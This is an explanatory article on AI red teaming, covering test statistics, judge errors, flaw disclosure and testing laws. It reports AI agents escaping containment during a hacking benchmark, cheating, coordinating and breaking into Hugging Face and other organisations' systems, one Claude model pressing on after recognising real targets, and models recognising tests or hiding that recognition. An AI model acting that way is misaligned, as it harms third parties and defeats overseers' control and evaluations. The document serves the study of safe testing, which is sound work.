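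Kaur, who works for the security firm APIsec, nevertheless defends clean results as strong evidence about common failures. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a model fails on 1 per cent of prompts or 0.5 per cent. No failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur points out that this is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. But a single failure is also about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would usually fail about five times. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

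### Why real attempts break the assumptions

Testers reuse ideas, so their attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 payslips are 12 basic forgeries with 25 variations of each. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent.

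Skilled testers adapt each attempt to the result of the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. A single campaign can still be informative. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one.

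To learn how often their campaign finds the flaw in an unsafe system, testers need a positive control, a system known to be flawed. The bank could secretly weaken a copy of the assistant and see whether the team finds the weakness. Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment was similar, and three of its four teams found the objective. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers find the flaws.

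An average can also hide large differences between attempts. A success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every forged payslip has a 1 per cent chance of working on each try, or that one payslip in 100 always works. After 100 tries with each, about 63 per cent of the payslips would have worked at least once in the first case, and only 1 per cent in the second. Testers have to repeat the same attempt to tell these cases apart. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5 per cent when prompts were repeated, even with the models' randomness setting at zero, and warns that testing each prompt once understates the risk in use.

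The hardest assumption to defend is that the attempts resemble future attacks. Testers can't randomly sample attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison is weak evidence about real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

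For ordinary use, testers can estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. A long-established method divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions examined, so 12 such types in 3,000 sessions give a chance of roughly 0.4 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance and checks them by sampling from 4,961 recorded sessions, where the researchers can calculate the true chance. These limits depend on random sampling, so the bank could use them for its honest applicants but not for a fraud ring that deliberately looks for new failures.

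### When the judge is wrong

In large campaigns, testers often use a language model as a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 10 real successes. The judge correctly flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20 transcripts. Its decisions are correct for about 98 per cent of the transcripts, yet the reported success rate is about 3 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent.

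*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If *α* is the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes the judge catches and *F* the share of failed attempts it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is *Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*). Testers who know *T* and *F* can calculate *α*, but when successes are rare, a small error in *F* can change the answer a lot. If the testers thought *F* was 3 per cent in this example, they would calculate a true rate slightly below zero. It would be safer for someone to read all 30 flagged transcripts, plus a random sample of the others to look for missed successes.

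A judge can also make equally vulnerable models look different. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But it misses more successes on one and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the reported success rates are 46 and 60 per cent respectively. Judges have made similar errors in practice, often mistaking a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

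*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with people's ratings of 6,642 answers from models under attack. On a balanced selection of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. The researchers had kept only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, so these were probably harder to judge than a random selection. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or about 22 per cent. The paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

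The judge's errors particularly inflate the success rates of attacks that try again until the judge flags an answer. With a 2 per cent false alarm rate, a judge would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 87 per cent of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for judge errors. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

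Checking by hand can overturn a result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a language model flagged possible sabotage by the AI systems under test. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms.

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and other responses that aren't refusals. The choice matters more as use increases, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 50 failures are expected in 50,000 queries.

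### Unequal effort and weak baselines

Some comparisons of jailbreak methods reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the methods. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The study generated 392 answers per request with its own method and picked the most promising, but generated only one with the rival. Even a method with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time.

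Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves by sending Llama 2, an older Meta model, 160 requests without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a high randomness setting and got at least one apparent success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best jailbreak scored 88 per cent on the same model, and many of the others scored less than 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak should beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

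Fair comparisons also need enough prompts. If one model fails 1 per cent of the time and another half as often, Kaur estimates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result applies only to the versions and safeguards they tested.

A successful attack may also give the attacker little of value. Feffer and colleagues note that testers routinely ask models how to build a bomb, although people can find related information on Wikipedia. An answer proves that the safeguard is weak, but not that the model has made anyone more dangerous. To measure the added danger, researchers could give one group a model and web search, give a similar group web search alone, and compare what they achieve. Some test requests are harmless. The 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included one for tips on adult dating apps.

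### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it does so throughout the red-team exercise, more prompts of the same kind won't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues measured whether several Anthropic models recognized that they were being tested. They gave each model simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. Another AI played the users and supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers searched the transcripts for unprompted mentions of a test. They also asked models directly whether an earlier conversation had been a test, or which of two transcripts was more likely to be from one. The real transcripts came from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

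On ordinary programming tasks, the best model picked out the simulation 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. The researchers found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident of not being caught.

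A newer model can recognise tests more often but mention them less often unprompted. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite later figures from the same institute, as reported by Anthropic, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent.

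Researchers hope to use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it covered. That doesn't establish that a model recognised a particular prompt as a test, so Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it thought it was in a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On a well-known set of exam questions, it added the symbol 99.7 per cent of the time and mentioned a test question in 17 per cent of the cases checked. The researchers then tried three families of detection methods on the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared, and none could reliably predict it.

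The symbol is an imperfect guide to whether the model recognises a test. In one set of scenarios about misbehaving agents, the original model mentioned in 13.5 per cent of cases that someone might be evaluating it, but the retrained model added the symbol in only 0.2 per cent. The training may have made the model recognise fewer tests, or the model may still recognise them without adding the symbol. Studies cited by Donnelly and colleagues also differ on how much recognition changes behaviour. Some found that editing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, while another found little effect on the answers of openly available models.

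### The "security theater" critique

Feffer and colleagues feared that companies could use red teaming as a stamp of approval. All six exercises they studied found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The companies often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues doubted that an internal team would ever recommend blocking a release, and thought that outside teams might recommend it but would often lack the power to enforce it.

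Some of this criticism is less true of later practice. OpenAI fixed the flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked to delay a release. Those requests are weaker evidence than the fix, because the public does not know whether red-team findings prompted them.

The complaint about reporting still applies. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR in September 2026 that transparency was "quite poor overall right now", although some evaluators publish their reports in full. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. At least one of the nine documents dates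 from 2023, so the finding doesn't reflect only current practice.

Some researchers reply that red teaming is meant to find problems, not to certify that a system is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism of success rates, because a team that only wants examples of bad behaviour doesn't need to estimate how common it is. Feffer and colleagues concede that in all six cases red teaming revealed harms that more systematic methods had missed. These are good arguments in defence of the testers, but they don't support a developer who cites an exercise that found no problems as proof of safety.

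### What another team needs to know

Feffer and colleagues want every report to include the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and any other tests of the system. Kaur's template adds the statistical details. For a test of forged payslips, the bank's report might include:

| Information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim and adversary | A fraud ring with no inside help succeeds with fewer than 1 per cent of forged payslips |
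| System tested | The version of 3 March on the public website, with the upload filter on |
| Effort | Four testers for 20 days, making 20 versions each of 60 forgeries |
| Result | Two loans approved in 1,200 attempts, with each payslip submitted once |
| Judging | Success means an approved loan in the test database; a person checked both |
| Positive control | The team beat a deliberately weakened copy in four of five campaigns |
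| Baseline | Loan officers working without the assistant approved 9 of the same 1,200 forgeries |
| Test recognition | The assistant mentioned a test in three replies; nobody questioned it afterwards |
| Gaps | No payslips in Polish and no attacks through staff accounts |
| Repairs | The bank changed its income check, and both forgeries then failed 100 times each |

The team should also record every attempt, including the exact input, the settings, the answer and the judge's decision. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because other researchers' logs lacked the detail needed to recalculate the results. If some attacks are too dangerous to publish, the bank can publish the counts and let a second team examine the full records privately.

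## What rules govern a test and the flaws it finds?

Testers can report only what the bank lets them collect and publish, so both sides should agree on those limits in the rules of engagement before testing starts. In ordinary security testing, the rules bind people who have read them, but an AI system under test may itself go beyond the agreed scope. This happened at several companies in 2026.

### What host and tester owe each other

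Sinha and colleagues want rules of engagement to set limits that prevent accidental losses and a timetable for disclosure, repair and publication. For the lending assistant, the rules might let testers forge payslips for invented applicants but forbid them to open a real customer's file. If a real customer's details appeared anyway, the testers would have to stop, phone a named manager and delete their copy. If another company hosts the assistant, the bank would also need that company's permission, because the bank can't consent to an attack on someone else's computers.

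Sinha and colleagues divide the duties roughly as follows:

| Subject | Host | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States the scope, the adversaries that matter most and the evidence it wants | Advises from experience, then keeps to the agreed rules and threat model |
| Legal protection | Protects testers who act in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the limits |
| Disclosure | Has a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
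| Warning others affected | Agrees who will do it and keeps the red team informed | Does it if that is its job, and otherwise considers checking that the host has |

After the test, the red team has to demonstrate each flaw and make a fair case for how serious it is. The host has to work with the team on a repair.

The rules also determine what outsiders can learn. If the bank excludes its help desk from the test, a clean report doesn't show whether callers can trick the staff. Charnock and colleagues describe exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but readers can't tell a clean review from a suppressed one, so the announcement gives them almost no assurance.

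AI companies can give testers better terms. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. The published version still left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

An invited tester has a contract, but a researcher who finds a flaw without an invitation depends on the law and on the company's goodwill. Many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, and a company can also sue the researcher or close their account.

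Security researchers have gained some legal protection. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that it took decades to develop a culture in which hackers can report vulnerabilities without risking prison and work productively with the companies they report to. Many companies now pay for such reports through bug bounties. Some also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

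People who test AI have less protection. Sinha and colleagues say that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The gap is wider for flaws unrelated to security. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year for finding problems in its software. The speaker says that researchers have no safe harbour and hardly any financial reward for finding other AI flaws, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer bounties.

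Suppose a researcher submits 500 applications from invented people to test whether a bank's lending assistant turns down too many applicants from certain districts. She has probably broken the bank's terms of use and may have broken the law. A bounty for security flaws wouldn't protect her, because she is looking for unfair lending.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal safe harbours. The paper's 34 authors include specialists in law and security as well as machine learning, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). Companies that worry about criminals claiming to be researchers could protect only people who stop once they have shown that a flaw exists and who report it promptly.

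A company's promise of safe harbour does not bind a prosecutor or another company whose data the researcher comes across. Some material is illegal to possess, whatever the purpose. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found only one that gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Child-safety experts told them that people might unintentionally distribute such material by attaching it to a report as evidence. Anyone who tests whether an image generator can produce it needs legal protection, which no developer can provide.

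### When the system under test leaves the agreed scope

A conventional scanning program attacks the addresses a tester gives it, but an AI agent chooses its own steps. When testers assess an agent's hacking skill by instructing it to break into something, it could reach the computers of a real company that never agreed to the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

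The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The company reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but expected the scoring program to also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this,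 so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A test without safeguards therefore needs stronger containment than the public product does.

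OpenAI also failed to monitor the agents' reasoning during these evaluations, although it monitored reasoning in much of its other work. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitor using what it had learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise a different incident.

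Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and the evaluations soon resumed. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

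OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into an OpenAI research cluster. Outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those events.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the evaluation environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

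In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, a model broke into a company's internet-facing application. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

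The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, a research model, realised that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

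Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation fits how the incidents began, since the models had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system was real. OpenAI's agents behaved worse in one respect, because they broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open.

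Checking every network connection before the test would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. To guard against unknown flaws, a host also has to watch the test while it runs and have someone ready to stop it.

Developers often hire outsiders to catch their own mistakes, but when several hire the same testing firm, its mistakes can also affect them all. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and in a separate case involving OpenAI's models. Irregular said Meta's incident came from the same problem as Anthropic's, and that it was strengthening the security of its tests.

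Both companies have since announced changes. OpenAI paused some training and began isolating tests more strictly. It now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

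Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on the firms it hires. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted training. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. Specifying this takes almost no effort, but Opus 4.7's behaviour shows why a host shouldn't rely on a model's judgement to keep a test within scope.

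### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that the lending assistant follows an instruction hidden in a payslip. She must first decide whom to tell. The bank runs the assistant, an AI company developed the model, and a third firm may supply the software that reads the payslip. Other banks may use the same model.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Those who found one often had to fill in several forms, because organisations that receive reports don't pass them on by default. The forms ranged from 7 fields on an OpenAI form to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. Some researchers instead post jailbreaks on social media, where both developers and criminals can read them.

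The recipient then has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it. Developers told the researchers that to do this, they need to know which model and version the person used, through which product, and where. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A flaw that appears on the bank's website might not appear when someone uses the same model directly, so without these details, the developer may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

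To reduce this work, the team built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send a report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a lot of detail. As a compromise, the form requires only six answers and shows further questions when they are relevant. The form may get more reports to the right people, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

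If the developer makes a repair, someone else should check it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it changed and why, and send this to the independent organisation that assessed it and to a body that oversees such assessors. The assessors would then retest the system in the settings where people actually use it and look for related regressions, meaning things that worked before the repair and no longer do. For example, the bank might make its assistant reject any payslip with small print, which would stop the forged payslip but also block thousands of honest ones.

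The proposal also covers flaws that involve several companies. A bank that uses another company's model would learn how the model performs in the bank's own setting, but not the developer's trade secrets.

Publication comes last, often after 90 days. The deadline gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. Even flaws discovered by misbehaving agents can go through this process. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to that company so it could write a patch.

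### The flaw-reporting trial at DEF CON 2024

DEF CON's 2024 competition tried out the first two steps, reporting and confirmation, on a large scale. The target was OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers had deliberately made the model card's claims too ambitious, to give participants plenty to disprove.

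The judges treated every report as a small scientific paper, asking whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a well-known failure.

McGregor and colleagues explain why one example was not enough. Lawyers have filed court papers that cited cases invented by language models. An invented case could be an error the developer already expects and has warned about, or it could come from a deeper problem, such as a model that invents cases far more often in one area of law. No one can tell which from a single bad answer, so the judges wanted evidence of a pattern.

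Participants found this frustrating, and during the event the judges added a $50 reward for an interesting single example while keeping the $500 reward for a systematic flaw. This encouraged people to continue, but it also led them to submit jailbreaks in large numbers for $50 each. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer objected, but after several conversations with the judges he began to submit systematic evidence. He finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out.

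The event also showed that it can be hard to tell which part of a system a report is about. The organisers had paired OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests. While processing reports, they discovered that this setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports therefore reflected this setting, which the participants couldn't see, and were weaker evidence about either model on its own.

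The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. CSET notes that the judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess the reports by hand. A company with millions of users would need a way to sort reports before assessing them. McGregor and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whose earlier reports were good, and publishing accepted reports as examples for newcomers.

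The judges paid participants who showed that OLMo's documentation needed to change, even if the model itself was not repaired. An accurate warning was an acceptable response, and for some AI flaws nobody knows of a better one.

### Flaws that no patch fully removes

Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, programs that recognise what is in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade with little progress. Developers can train a model on the altered pictures they know about, but attackers can make new ones.

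Cybersecurity has a few flaws like this too. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. To save time, a processor starts work that is likely to be needed, and even when it discards that work, traces may remain that reveal secret data. Specialists consider Spectre unpatchable in general, because removing it completely would make processors much slower. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is another such flaw. Its design is insecure, but too many networks depend on it for anyone to replace it.

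The industry manages such flaws by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding layers of defence. The bank can do the same with doctored payslips. It can train the assistant to ignore the hidden sentences found so far, prevent it from waiving any document check, and have a loan officer approve large loans, so that an attacker who fools the model still doesn't get the money. Sinha and colleagues think AI has one advantage over internet routing, because its users are not yet locked into insecure designs. That advantage will shrink as companies build more of their business around AI systems.

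The usual 90-day disclosure deadline is based on the assumption that a patch can be ready by then. If there is no patch, a researcher who publishes on schedule alerts attackers to a weakness that remains open. But if she waits for a complete fix, she may never publish, and customers will trust the system more than they should. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines and coordination among more of the affected parties, especially for models that people can download. The developer of such a model can't repair the copies others already have.

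They also recommend recording a class of flaw separately from each instance of it. Cybersecurity already does this with two public lists. Common Weakness Enumeration describes general kinds of mistake, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures records specific flaws in particular products. For the lending assistant, the class might be "follows instructions in documents that applicants upload", and one instance might be "the version of 3 March approved a loan because of a sentence in a payslip's footer".

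The bank can close the record of the instance once that payslip and slight variations of it reliably fail, but the record of the class should stay open. If the bank kept only one record, closing it would suggest that uploaded documents were now safe, while leaving it open would hide that the bank had stopped a known attack. A separate record of the class also helps other banks, which may never see that payslip but can test their own assistants for the same weakness.

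### The extraction flaw that reappeared at Google

On 11 July 2023, Nasr and colleagues discovered a flaw that let them extract training text from ChatGPT. They told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publication. They believed the attack was specific to ChatGPT because it did not work on any other commercial language model they had tested.

The disclosure process worked by ordinary standards, and OpenAI patched the flaw. But Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to poor coordination.

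They are probably right, but a private warning to Google in August 2023 would not have been an obvious step, because the researchers had no evidence that the flaw affected anyone except OpenAI. After they published, any developer could have tested new models for it. Nobody seems to have had the job of turning one company's patched flaw into a test for every later model. A record of this class of flaw would have made that job easier, if developers checked it before each release.

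### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 public reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

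Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

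The 86 per cent figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that read a report, retrained its model and said nothing would count as not responding. Companies may keep quiet about a repair because the details could help attackers, or because they had already found the problem themselves. The study can't show how often companies make repairs without announcing them.

The study also has errors in the other direction. If a company announced a new safeguard that didn't work, the study would still count it as a response as long as it looked proportionate. It also leaves out findings that exit clauses or confidentiality agreements kept from the public.

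The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs similar formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Developers could provide some of these on their own by publishing a dated reply to each significant finding, stating what they changed and who retested it. They could withhold the technical details of a flaw that is still dangerous until it is fixed.

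## Which laws and standards ask for independent testing?

A few governments no longer leave outside scrutiny entirely up to developers, but none of the laws below requires a developer to have an outsider attack its model. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to attack those models, but lets them use their own staff. Illinois will require an independent auditor from 2028, though the auditor won't have to attack the models.

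| Law | Who is bound | Adversarial testing | Independence | Data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Their developers | Required | Not required | Public summary of training data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that supply them | Not named, but systems must resist attacks | Not required for lending systems | Quality, origin and poisoning | The same |
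| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Not required | Required for the annual audit | Not covered | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Not required | Not required | Not covered | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers that seek state designation | Not required | Required of verifiers | Not covered | Loss of designation |
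| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Not required | Required of auditors | Not covered | Removal from the registry |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests. The Act's preamble allows either internal or outside testers, so NPR describes third-party evaluation as something the Act recommends but does not require.

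The EU's Code of Practice for these developers, published in July 2025, goes further by having signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, which resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55, but can show in some other way that it does.

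On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, for example when the developer's documents don't give it enough information. This is the closest the Act comes to compulsory outside testing, with the advantage that the developer doesn't choose the testers. Its value will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

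The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the rules for high-risk systems apply to the bank's lending assistant. Under Article 10, the supplier must know where the training and test data came from, examine it for bias, and make it representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model fail, such as a doctored payslip.

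None of this requires the bank to hire a red team. For lending systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The bank also has longer to prepare, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. These rules will apply to systems like the lending assistant from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

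### What an Illinois auditor has to check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, with support from AI companies (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026). The law's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

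The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, an independent third party must audit each year whether the developer has met these requirements and whether its internal controls are adequate. This is less than the "independent inspections of AI systems" that the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says the law enables.

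The framework has to describe the developer's approach to "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards, but the Act sets no minimum. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will attack every new model for 20 days. Its auditor should ask for proof that they did, and the state can fine the developer if they didn't. If a second developer writes that it will consider outside testing case by case, it could go a year without any and still pass its audit. The DEF CON contest of 2024 had the same weakness, because it judged a model against its own model card.

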